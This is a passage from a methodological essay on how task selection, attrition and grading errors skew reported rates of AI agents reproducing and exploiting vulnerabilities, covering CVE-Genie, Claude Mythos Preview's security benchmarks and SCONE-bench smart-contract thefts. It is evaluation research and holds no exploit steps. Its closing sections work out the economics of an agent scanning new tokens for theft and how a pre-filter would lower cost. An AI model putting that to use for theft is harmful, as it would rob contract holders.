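The first step removes about 98% of the list, leaving 841 CVEs. A CVE qualified if its entry linked to the source code on GitHub, or if it named the affected versions and their code was public. This excludes almost all closed-source products, but 841 still looks low for such a broad rule. CVE-Bench found 40 critical vulnerabilities in open-source web applications in six weeks, a pace of more than 300 a year. CVE-Genie has only 383 web vulnerabilities of any severity for a full year. Unless those six weeks were unusual, the search probably missed many CVEs that met the rule.

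Ullah and colleagues argue that the 841 entries are still representative. About 55% of them belong to the 25 most dangerous types of flaw, the same share as in the full list, and 49% have no public exploit, compared with roughly 50% of the full list. These checks are useful, but two matching traits are weak evidence when 98% of the entries are missing. The 841 may or may not involve smaller, less widely used or less well-defended software than the full list does.

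The second step lost 413 CVEs. Of these, 198 ran out of budget in all three runs, mostly by reaching the cost limit rather than the time limit. Seven needed Windows, macOS or a Microsoft web server, which the Linux test machine could not provide. The paper does not break down the other 208 by cause, but it mentions missing documentation, unavailable components and the lack of a public exploit.

The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen successes and 50 randomly chosen failures by hand. All 50 successes were genuine, but in 12 of the failures the agents had written a correct exploit that CVE-Genie wrongly rejected. If the same share applies to all 413 failures, about 100 of them were reproduced, and the true reproduction rate is about 63% rather than 51%.

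### The losses are not random

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, breaks the results down by type of software. Libraries, which other programs use as building blocks, are easy to install, and their vulnerabilities made it from the list to the test far more often than those in complete applications.

| Type of software | Share of the 841 | Reproduced | Share of the 428 |
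|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 27% | 163 of 224 (73%) | 38% |
| Web applications | 46% | 171 of 383 (45%) | 40% |
| Desktop applications | 4% | 6 of 34 (18%) | 1% |

Small details in a project's documentation could determine whether CVE-Genie reproduced a vulnerability. It reproduced none of the vulnerabilities in the forum software Discourse, because Discourse's installation file only links to instructions on the web, which the agents could not access. These failures are unrelated to how hard Discourse is to attack.

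The two versions of the paper disagree on whether a public exploit helped. The longer version says 54% of the reproduced CVEs had no public exploit, while the 2026 version says 46%. The longer version's counts for the 25 most common types of flaw support the lower figure. Across those types, CVE-Genie reproduced 178 of 319 CVEs (56%) with a public exploit and 117 of 271 (43%) without one. So the filter favours well-documented vulnerabilities, but only moderately.

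A bigger problem for anyone using the 428 to measure what AI can do is that a vulnerability enters the set only if an AI system has already exploited it. In a trial on 60 CVEs, the agents installed the software correctly for 32, but half of those dropped out because the agents could not exploit them. The agents produced a valid check for 15 of the remaining 16. A model about as capable as the ones inside CVE-Genie (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, from 2025), given the same information, would score close to 100% on the vulnerabilities that were kept, whatever its rate on the full list. Ullah and colleagues built the system mainly to supply data for security research, where this matters less. An evaluator could avoid the problem by keeping every correctly installed vulnerability and having a person write the missing exploits, but that would bring back some of the cost.

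Newer models would probably rescue many of the 413. They would do nothing for the closed-source products lost at the first step.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Attrition doesn't bias the estimate if the model would do equally well on the lost tasks and the kept ones. Its results on the lost tasks are unknown, but an evaluator can calculate how much they could change the estimate.

Suppose the sampling frame holds N tasks, the evaluator can test n of them, and the model solves s. The model's success rate across the whole frame is at least s / N, if it would fail every untested task, and at most (s + N − n) / N, if it would solve them all. With 400 tasks in the frame, 40 testable and 10 solved, the success rate is 25% on the tested tasks but could be anywhere from 10/400 = 2.5% to 370/400 = 92.5% across the frame.

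The gap between the two bounds is (N − n) / N, the share of tasks lost, so doubling both the frame and the test leaves it unchanged. If a model solved half of CVE-Genie's 428 vulnerabilities, its success rate on the 841 would lie between 25% and 75%. For the roughly 40,000 in the whole window, the bounds would be 0.5% and 99.5%.

The example with 400 tasks is close to a real case. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, searched a public database for seven types of web vulnerability and found 744 candidates. To keep the experiments manageable, they dropped every project larger than 30 megabytes, which left 224. Further conditions, such as access to the exact vulnerable version of the code, reduced these to 80. The best agent rebuilt and exploited 18 of the 80 (22.5%) within three tries. The bounds on its success rate across all 744 candidates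 are 2.4% and 91.7%.

Those bounds are somewhat too wide, because a few of the dropped candidates may not have been in web applications. Removing entries outside the target population does not distort the estimate. But the 520 large projects were dropped only for convenience, and real attackers do not avoid large applications. Liu and colleagues found that agents struggled most with software that needs several components working together, so the true rate on the 744 was probably below 22.5%.

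An evaluator who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the lost tasks. For the 400-task example, the options look like this:

| Assumption about the 360 untested tasks | Rate in the frame |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% to 92.5% |
| The model's rate on them is between half and twice its tested rate | 14% to 48% |
| They are no easier than the tested tasks | 2.5% to 25% |
| They are equally hard on average | 25% |

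Most published results rely on the last row without stating it. The third row has counterexamples, even though software that is hard to rebuild sounds hard to attack. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) could not rebuild the environment for CVE-2021-44228, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that attackers had exploited on a huge scale within days of its disclosure.

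A weaker assumption, that lost and kept tasks are equally hard *within* each type of software, lets the evaluator reweight the results. If a model solved 80% of the library tasks among CVE-Genie's 428 and 40% of the rest, its raw rate would be 55%, because libraries make up 38% of the set. Weighting libraries at 27%, their share of the 841, would lower the rate to 51%. Reweighting corrects for the mix of software types but not for differences within a type, such as the missing Discourse vulnerabilities. The rates also have to come from the model being tested, because tasks that are hard for one system may not be hard for another. Liu and colleagues' best agent reproduced no SQL injection flaws (a common type of database flaw), while CVE-Genie reproduced 11 of 21.

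A small amount of data on the lost tasks is better than any assumption about them. Suppose the evaluator draws 20 of the 360 lost tasks at random, pays experts to rebuild all 20, and finds that the model solves 3. The estimate for the frame becomes (10 + 0.15 × 360) / 400 = 16%. The 95% interval is still wide, at about 5% to 37%, but it no longer depends on a guess about how hard the lost tasks are.

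### A set chosen for variety

These calculations need a value for N, which a curated set doesn't have. Lotfi and colleagues, who also built an automated reproduction system, hand-picked 102 CVEs from 2020 to 2025, all in open-source software. They chose them to cover many types of flaw, several programming languages, old and recent entries, good and bad descriptions, and cases with and without a public exploit. The system reproduced 71 (70%), some with human help.

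Such a selection cannot show how often the system would succeed on the CVEs published in a given month, because rare types make up a larger share of the set than of the database. Although the CVEs were chosen for variety, at least 19 of the 102 are in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

Lotfi and colleagues name all 31 failures and give reasons. In 15 cases the exploit code was at fault, in 11 the environment was at least part of the problem, and in five the researchers had no way to verify the result. But they also excluded some CVEs in advance because their setup could not reproduce them, and they do not say how many. If there were 20, counting them as failures would make the success rate 71 of 122, or 58%. It is also unclear how they separated exclusions from failures, because the paper's example of an excluded CVE also appears in its list of failures.

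The 70% is no evidence that this system is better than CVE-Genie. The models, the rules on human help and the CVEs all differed.

### Wrong grades

Even a perfect sample gives a wrong success rate if the grader miscounts successes. Gezgin and colleagues measured this error in 338 runs in which language models wrote exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. A run passed if the exploit finished without an error and reported success. In some runs, the exploit also had to reach a suspect point in the code.

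By this standard, 116 runs succeeded. The researchers then traced what each exploit did and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable code. The other 51 (44%) were false successes, so the success rate falls from 34% to 19%. Both rates come from the same tasks and runs, so task selection doesn't explain the difference. Even 19% may be too high, because a program can reach vulnerable code without triggering the flaw.

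The 44% should not be applied to other studies, because graders vary widely. *AnyPoC* (2026) reports that, on a set that deliberately included false bug reports, about half of the candidate exploits from ordinary agents did not work or were invalid. Its own system, which checks exploits more strictly, produced almost no such failures. Manual review found no false successes among CVE-Genie's 50.

Grading errors are easier to correct than selection errors, because the evaluator already has the results and can recheck a random sample of them. Correcting for attrition requires information about tasks that nobody ran. In the 400-task example, suppose a manual review rejects seven of the ten successes. The success rate among the tested tasks drops from 25% to 7.5%, but the bounds on the rate for the whole frame change little, from 2.5% and 92.5% to about 1% and 91%.

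A grading error can also become a selection error, because when CVE-Genie wrongly rejects a working exploit, it removes the vulnerability from the set. This probably affects some types of flaw more than others. For flaws that slow or crash a program, the check sometimes depends on a time or memory limit, so the same exploit could pass on one computer and fail on another.

### Comparing the kept tasks with the dropped ones

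*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for selection bias directly. It examines how coding agents handle the short, casual requests that real users write. The study started from 1,229 programming tasks in two established benchmarks. Its method needed task descriptions with several kinds of information, which ruled out 826 tasks, and a quality check removed another 22. The study then compared the remaining 381 tasks with the 848 excluded ones, using the original descriptions for both.

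| | 381 selected | 848 excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average lines changed in the correct solution | 134 | 94 |
| Effective number of software projects | 13.9 | 11.0 |

(The last row gives the number of equally represented projects that would produce the same concentration of tasks. A higher number means a more even spread.)

The table shows a bias towards harder tasks, although Kim and colleagues conclude that their selection is not biased because the selected tasks are not easier, smaller or more concentrated. The nine-point gap in the model's success rate between selected and unselected tasks would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The model's success rate on all 1,229 tasks is about 60%, so the selection lowered it by six points. Tasks that the model could solve were roughly three-quarters as likely to be selected as those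 it could not.

Because of this selection, 53.9% is a poor estimate of how the model performs on the original benchmarks. The selection does not undermine the study's main finding, that realistic requests lower success rates by an average of 6.4 points across seven models, because that comparison uses two wordings of the same 381 tasks.

Kim and colleagues could measure the bias because they could still run the excluded tasks. When evaluators lose vulnerabilities because they cannot rebuild the software, they have to compare the lost vulnerabilities with the rest on whatever the public record contains, such as severity, type of flaw or patch size. In Kim and colleagues' study, comparing patch sizes would have been enough to identify the direction of the bias, since the selected tasks needed longer solutions and were harder to solve.

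## One model on seven task sets: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Tests of hacking ability seldom allow a comparison as direct as Kim and colleagues', but the results for Claude Mythos Preview come close. In spring 2026, Anthropic and academic researchers tested the model on seven sets of security tasks, and its success rate ranged from 0.14% to 100%.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave only selected companies and open-source developers access, for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Cybench, CyberGym and a test on the Firefox browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds tests on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and on a large collection of open-source projects. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee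 and Brumley, 2026) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describe the other two of the seven task sets.

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that continuously feeds generated input to open-source programs to make them crash. An entry point is a place where a program receives this input.

| Task set | Selection rule | What the model received | What counted as success | Rate |
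|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions, of which Anthropic ran 35 | The puzzle | Solving it (average of ten tries) | 100% |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known, reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs | Source code and a description of the bug | Triggering that bug in one try | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | 50 categories of crashes found by an earlier Claude model | All the crashes, with one category as a starting point | Running the attacker's code, with outer defences removed | 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) |
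| Linux kernel | 100 CVEs from 2024 and 2025, cut to 40 by the model itself | CVE number and a pointer to a code change | Gaining administrator rights | More than half of the 40 |
| ExploitBench | 41 V8 bugs from a public tracker | Description and patch | Running the attacker's code at least once in six tries, defences on | 21 of 41 (51%) |
| ExploitGym | 898 known bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Description and an input that triggers the bug | Running the attacker's code through that bug within two hours, defences off | 157 of 898 (17.5%) |
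| OSS-Fuzz | About 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects | The entry point, with no hint of a bug | Taking full control of the program in one run | 10 of about 7,000 (0.14%) |

The model's settings varied between tests. For the tests in the system card, Anthropic used the default level of effort and turned off extended reasoning. For ExploitGym, it used the maximum effort. Anthropic staff write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that all models in ExploitGym received identical prompts, but according to Wang and colleagues, Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

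### Two Firefox bugs behind almost every success

The Firefox result shows most clearly how much a rate can depend on a few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found many crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic then turned the crashes into a test. The model being tested worked on a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. In each trial, the model was told to start from one of 50 categories of crashes, but it could look at all of them and choose which one to develop into an attack. There were five trials per category, or 250 in total.

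Mythos Preview achieved full code execution in 181 trials and partial control in another 29. Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. Anthropic then repeated the test without the crashes from those bugs.

| | All crashes | Without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, full code execution | 72.4% | 4.4% |
| Mythos Preview, full or partial | 84.0% | 85.2% |
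| Claude Opus 4.6, full or partial | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full or partial | 4.4% | 12.0% |

Anthropic's system card shows the second test's results in a bar chart and does not give the 4.4% in its text. The figure comes from *Section 3*, an outside summary of the card that transcribes the charts. It is probably right, because the summary's figures for the first test match the counts Carlini and colleagues published (181 of 250 is 72.4%, and 210 of 250 is 84.0%). The card's text also reports that Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs in all, so the model must have had some success without the favoured pair. The summary also gives 4.4% for Sonnet 4.6 in the first test, so there is a small chance of a copying error.

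Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 250, so the second test was probably as large as the first. In that case, 4.4% is 11 trials.

The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 67% to 78% for 181 successes in 250 trials. That interval applies to running the same test again with the same crashes. Anthropic did so for a later report and got 70.8%, well inside the interval. But it gives almost no information about how the model would do on other bugs. Similarly, opening the same two locks many times shows that someone can reliably open those two, but gives little evidence about whether they can open others.

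The formula for clustered trials corrects for repeated attempts at one task. It would not help if the evaluator grouped the trials by starting category, because runs from different categories ended up at the same bugs, so the groups were not independent either. The model is known to have exploited four distinct Firefox bugs in the 250 trials. Anthropic does not report how many distinct bugs lay behind the 50 categories, so readers cannot calculate the share of bugs the model exploited.

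Removing the two bugs was a severe test, because Anthropic already knew that the model depended on them. A random change in the task set would usually affect the rate less, but it could easily affect it as much. Suppose each bug belonged to a different category, and an evaluator had tested the model on a random half of the 50 categories. About one time in four, that half would have excluded both bugs, and the evaluator might have published a rate near 4% instead of near 72%.

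Removing the two bugs also changed the order of the weaker models. Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on the full set but worse on the reduced one. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet could recognise the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once those two were gone. Mythos Preview's combined rate for full and partial control hardly changed, so a report that counted partial control as success would not have shown that any result depended on the two bugs.

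The 72.4% rate is still a valid measure of how often the model could find and exploit a good bug in a collection that contained at least two. The test is realistic in letting the model choose, since real attackers also look for the easiest bug and ignore the rest. To estimate the risk to Firefox users, an evaluator would also need to know how often a new version contains such a bug, but this test covers only one version. The trials also began with known crashes and left out defences that a real attacker would face. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the result.

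### A model that chose its own tasks

In the Linux test, the model helped select the tasks. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 CVEs and other known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick the ones that looked exploitable. It picked 40. They then asked it to write an exploit for each, combining it with other flaws if necessary, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. They do not give the exact number of successes or explain how they compiled the original 100.

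Such a filter makes sense because many flaws are impossible to exploit, and failing on those is not evidence about the model's ability. But as with CVE-Genie, an AI system's ability partly determined which flaws entered the test. The filter would have removed any flaw that a skilled person could exploit but the model did not understand.

If the model succeeded on 21 of the 40, the smallest number above half, its rate on the full list was between 21% and 81%, depending on how it would have done on the other 60. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, because the model had set those 60 aside as unpromising.

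The model may also have relied on memory for some of its successes. Carlini and colleagues say that in a few cases it referred to published guides to exploiting the same flaw. They doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. They describe two of the Linux exploits in detail, but they say they chose the two that best show what the model can do, so these examples can't be used to estimate its success rate.

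### How far a rate moves when the tasks stay the same

The choice of tasks does not by itself explain why the seven rates range from 100% to 0.14%. ExploitBench and ExploitGym each have results for one fixed set of tasks under several rules, and those rates also vary widely.

ExploitBench divides an attack on V8 into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks each step, without a human or AI judge, and repeats the check with a different memory layout so an exploit cannot pass by luck. V8's usual defences are on. The model receives the patch that fixed the bug and has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action.

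In the basic version of the test, with three tries per bug, Mythos Preview reached the faulty code in all 41 cases, triggered the bug in 37, got past V8's internal sandbox in 21 and ran its own code in 18. Its success rate therefore ranges from 44% to 100%, depending on which step counts as success. Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, also reached the faulty code in all 41 cases but never got past the sandbox, so its rate ranges from 0% to 100%.

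The success rate also depends on the number of tries. The 21 of 41 in the first table comes from Cheng and colleagues, who combined the basic version with a second one, in which the test software sent the model reminders and encouragement. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 bugs in the first version and 16 in the second, and on 21 in at least one of them. The 51% is therefore the share of bugs it solved at least once in six tries, three per version. Lee and Brumley report that on the 18 bugs it solved in the basic version, the model typically succeeded in two of three tries. If it also averaged two of three on those bugs, its single-try success rate across all 41 was about 29%.

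The two publications give conflicting accounts of who did the testing. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them.

ExploitGym is far larger, with 898 tasks, of which 520 involve bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model has to obtain a secret that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the model used the intended bug. Wang and colleagues reran the test with some rules changed.

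| Rules | Solved by Mythos Preview | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two hours, defences off, intended bug only | 157 | 17.5% |
| Any bug counts | 226 | 25.2% |
| Six hours instead of two | 204 | 22.7% |
| Defences on | 45 | 5.0% |

Wang and colleagues turned the defences on only for tasks the model had already solved with them off, so the last row assumes that it would have failed all the others. The six-hour figure comes from a separate run in which the model had solved 127 tasks by the two-hour mark, 30 fewer than in the main run. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it shows that even a test with 898 tasks can give noticeably different results when repeated.

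The judge used for Mythos Preview probably added little error. It agreed with human experts in 56 of the 58 cases checked, and both mistakes were accepting an exploit that had used a different bug. At that rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong.

A bigger uncertainty is how many of the 898 tasks are possible. Wang and colleagues had no working exploit for most of them and acknowledge that some of the bugs may not be exploitable. All the models together solved 239, including the longer runs, so the number of exploitable tasks is between 239 and 898, and Mythos Preview's success rate on those tasks is between 66% and 17.5%. The Linux test avoided this problem by letting the model select which bugs were exploitable, while ExploitGym counts any impossible tasks as failures, so neither gives the success rate for exploitable bugs.

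### Separating selection from the rest

Anthropic's work with Google's OSS-Fuzz project lets us split most of the gap between the highest and lowest rates into parts. In April, Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reported a rerun on a subset of about 830 entry points with a known crash-causing input. The model still received no hint about where the bug was. The *System Card* also gives the share of CyberGym tasks in which the model caused any crash at all. This adds a third point of comparison, because CyberGym also takes its bugs from OSS-Fuzz.

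| Test | Targets | Hint | Success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known bug in each | Description | Any crash | 97.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, June | Known crash in each | None | Any crash | 76.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, April | All entry points | None | Any crash | About 9% |
| OSS-Fuzz, April | All entry points | None | Full control | 0.14% |

The rate falls by a factor of nearly 700 from the top row to the bottom. Removing the description accounts for a factor of about 1.3, although this step also changes the software, since CyberGym uses old versions and OSS-Fuzz uses patched ones. Widening the selection from entry points with a known crash to all entry points accounts for a factor of nine. The stricter definition of success accounts for the largest factor, about 60.

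The two OSS-Fuzz runs provide one of the best available measurements of how task selection affects results, since both used the same model and the same kind of software, and neither gave hints. The model took full control of 10 targets in April and 12 in June, and caused roughly 610 crashes in April and 637 in June. The filter removed more than 6,000 entry points but practically no successes, so the rates of both outcomes rose about ninefold.

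The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic described the grades somewhat differently in June and may have changed other details. Anthropic also does not say where the known crashes came from. If some came from the model's own runs in April, the June set favours tasks that this model had already solved. Either rate could be the right one to report, depending on the attacker. The lower rate applies to an attacker who points the model at any part of any project, and the higher one to an attacker who already knows which parts are fragile.

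The two versions of the Firefox test isolate the effect of task selection even better, because Anthropic describes the set-up as identical apart from the missing crashes. The drop from 72.4% to 4.4% therefore comes almost entirely from the change in tasks. But the two most useful bugs were deliberately removed, so the drop is closer to a worst case than to the difference an evaluator should expect between two honest selections.

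Success rates differ less within ExploitGym, and these differences are perhaps more typical. Under the same time limit and with defences off, Mythos Preview solved 20.6% of the tasks in ordinary programs, 20.5% of those in V8 and 6.2% of those in the Linux kernel. An evaluator who tested only kernel bugs would have reported about a third of the overall rate. Among the V8 bugs, models succeeded more often on those reported by people than on those found by automatic testing. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with a clear and serious effect, whereas automatic testing also finds many crashes without such an effect. The success rate can therefore depend on how the bugs were found, even when they are all in the same software.

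Comparisons between the benchmarks are harder to interpret. With defences on, Mythos Preview solved 44% of ExploitBench's V8 bugs and only 9% of ExploitGym's. Part of the gap comes from the number of tries, since the estimate for a single try on ExploitBench is 29%. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, which ExploitGym withholds, and it limits turns, while ExploitGym limits time. The choice of bugs probably contributed too. ExploitBench took its bugs from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which, judging by its name, should favour bugs that people have managed to exploit. ExploitGym's V8 tasks include many bugs found by automatic testing. The published results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the remaining 20 points.

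The same is true of the Linux kernel, where the model solved 6% of ExploitGym's tasks and more than half of the 40 it had picked for itself from Anthropic's list. The model's selection cannot fully explain the gap, because even if all 60 flaws it discarded count as failures, it solved at least 21% of the list, more than three times its ExploitGym rate. ExploitGym's two-hour limit probably contributed, since one of the exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe took most of a day. ExploitGym's rule that only the intended bug counts probably contributed too, because in Anthropic's test the model could combine several flaws.

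Cybench is the least informative of the seven task sets about selection. Anthropic left out five of the 40 puzzles for technical reasons, and Mythos Preview scored 100% on the other 35. If it had failed all five omitted puzzles, its success rate would have been 87.5%. The perfect score mainly shows that the puzzles had become too easy. Opus 4.6 also scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, although it was far behind Mythos Preview on every harder test.

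### What newer models score

The June report also contains results for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 4.8, a general-use model.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, intended bug triggered | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Firefox 147, full code execution | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz subset, any crash | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
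| OSS-Fuzz subset, full control | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 |

How much better one model is than another depends heavily on the test. Opus 4.8 is five points behind Mythos Preview on CyberGym and 62 points behind on Firefox. Someone deciding whether Opus 4.8 needs the same restrictions as Mythos Preview would draw opposite conclusions from those two results. Mythos 5 appears clearly better than Mythos Preview on Firefox but barely better elsewhere. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's Firefox successes came from two bugs, so Mythos 5 may just be more reliable at exploiting them. A version of the June test without those bugs would have settled the question, but Anthropic did not publish one.

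On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 ran its own code on more than half of the 41 bugs in the basic version, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. But Mythos 5 had five tries at each bug and Mythos Preview had three, so part of the gain may come from the extra tries. The average number of steps is a fairer comparison because it does not automatically rise with the number of tries. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps when encouraged to keep going and 10.44 without encouragement.

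Anthropic no longer runs Cybench because the newest models solve all of it. For the later Claude Opus 5, it reported results on ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox, ExploitGym and a new test called CyScenarioBench, but not on CyberGym. Anthropic has thus stopped reporting the two sets with the highest rates, so an average over the remaining tests would understate progress. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that, on OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 is nearly equal to Mythos 5 at finding bugs but well behind it at exploiting them. Anthropic (2026) has since offered two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, to security teams.

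## SCONE-bench: robbed contracts against newly deployed ones

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, such as Ethereum, that hold money and carry out trades and loans automatically. Their code is usually public, and a flaw in it can let a stranger take the money.

Evaluators can therefore measure an attack in dollars by copying the blockchain as it stood on a given day and seeing how much an AI agent can take from the copy. Xiao, Killian and colleagues published such a benchmark, SCONE-bench, in December 2025. They worked in a programme run by Anthropic and MATS, a research-training organisation. An agent gets an hour per contract and succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 more ether, or 0.1 more BNB on Binance's blockchain, than it started with. The team reported results for three samples.

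| | All past thefts | Thefts after training cutoffs | New contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 405 | 34 | 2,849 |
| Exploited | 207 | 19 | 2 |
| Success rate | 51.1% | 55.9% | 0.07% |
| Simulated takings | $550.1 million | $4.6 million | $3,694 |
| Models pooled | Ten | Three | Two |
| Tries per model | Eight | Eight | One |

The past thefts come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of real attacks that volunteers have reproduced as runnable scripts. A panel of three language models removed attacks that exploited people or stolen passwords rather than code, and human reviewers settled the disagreements. A theft counts as solved if any of the pooled models succeeded in any attempt, so the 51.1% reflects up to 80 attempts per contract. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after its cutoff (65%), for $3.7 million.

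Xiao and colleagues drew the new contracts from a date window, starting with all 9,437,874 contracts deployed on Binance's blockchain between 1 April and 1 October 2025. They kept the 73,542 that follow the standard token format. Of these, 39,000 had traded in September, 23,500 of those had published source code, and 2,849 of those had at least $1,000 available for trading on 3 October. None had a known flaw. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each went through the list once, and both found the same two flaws. The flaws were real, and four days later a thief who had independently found one of them used it to take about $1,000.

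### Why the rates differ by a factor of 800

The success rate on any set of contracts is a product:

success rate = v × s,

where v is the share of contracts with a flaw that can be exploited for profit, and s is the share of those flawed contracts that the agent exploits. Every contract in the two theft samples had already lost money to an attacker, so v is 1 and the success rate is simply s. Among the new contracts, v is unknown and evidently tiny.

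If the agents were as good on the new contracts as on the recent thefts, v would be 0.07% / 55.9%, or about one contract in 800, which means three or four flawed contracts on the whole list. But the agents had one try per contract instead of eight, so s was probably lower. If it was 20%, about ten of the contracts were flawed. With only two successes, we can't tell whether flaws are rare and agents usually catch them, or more common and agents usually miss them. The product of v and s is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.25%. An expert audit of 100 randomly chosen contracts would most likely find no flaws.

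The liquidity filter probably lowered v. A contract that thieves had emptied in June would not have had $1,000 left in October, so the list underrepresents contracts with flaws easy enough to have been found already. The test date also affected how much could be taken. Xiao and colleagues estimate that one of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when they tested it but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June.

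The value of v also depends on what counts as vulnerable. In *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025), researchers wrote attacks by hand for 143 contracts labelled vulnerable and could exploit only 91 (64%). *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022) summarises work by Perez and Livshits (2021), who found that thieves had exploited no more than 2% of the contracts that six academic projects had reported as vulnerable. Using the share of flagged contracts as v would therefore overestimate the success rate, perhaps by a lot.

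Selecting contracts by a known outcome, here a successful theft, can also bias s. Each robbed contract had a flaw that at least one attacker could find and use. The list omits flaws that nobody has exploited, which are probably harder to exploit on average, so 55.9% is likely too high for flawed contracts in general. The samples also differ in that the new contracts are all tokens on one blockchain, while the robbed ones span three blockchains and include other types.

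### Matching the rate to the risk

The 55.9% figure is the right one for judging what share of the thefts people commit could also be committed by AI agents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This holds for thefts that volunteers had reproduced and that passed the filter for attacks on code. Many large thefts would not pass that filter. For example, the largest theft in a list of 2026 losses republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC was carried out with a compromised private key, which the thief used to take $27.3 million from Step Finance.

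For an attacker who scans every new token, the relevant rate is 0.07%. One GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average, so the cost of each find was

$1.22 / 0.0007 ≈ $1,740.

The average exploit brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of about $109, which is too little to show that such scanning is profitable. The whole scan cost $3,476 and the larger flaw was worth only about $2,500, so an attacker who found just one would have lost money. Even if scans of a list this size find two flaws on average, a second scan would find one or none about four times in ten.

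Attackers can improve these odds by raising v or s. If a cheap first check removed 90% of the contracts without removing any flawed ones, v would rise tenfold and the cost per find would fall to about $174. Better models raise s, but s cannot exceed 1, so even a perfect agent could succeed only on the flawed contracts.

Combining figures from the two samples gives a badly wrong estimate of an attacker's earnings. The 19 recent thefts brought in an average of $242,000 each. Multiplying that by the 0.07% success rate gives $170 per contract scanned, but the agents actually took $1.30. The list of thefts overstates the amount that can typically be stolen as well as the share of contracts that are flawed, probably because people are more likely to rob, report and reproduce contracts that hold more money.

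### Tasks a model may remember

Using only tasks that date from after the training cutoff also excludes those a model may have memorised. Public write-ups of a theft often name the faulty function, and some include a working attack, so Xiao and colleagues reported the recent thefts separately.

The agents did slightly better on the recent thefts than on the older ones. Three models together solved 19 of the 34 recent contracts (56%), while all ten together solved at most 188 of the 371 older ones (51%). If memory had helped much, the agents should have done worse on the recent thefts. The comparison is weak, because 34 contracts is a small sample and the recent thefts may have been easier for other reasons.

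A window of this kind also depends on using the correct cutoff. An early version of the post, quoted in OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, used March 2025 for all the models, but the current version gives June 2025 for Opus 4.5. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025) reported 17 successes out of 34 and $4.5 million, which was probably the result for Opus 4.5 under the earlier date. If so, correcting the date raised the model's success rate from 50% to 65% and cut the value of its exploits by $0.8 million, without any new runs. It would also mean that Opus 4.5 had solved only four of the 14 contracts it might have read about, a lower rate than on the later ones, whereas memorisation should have made it higher.

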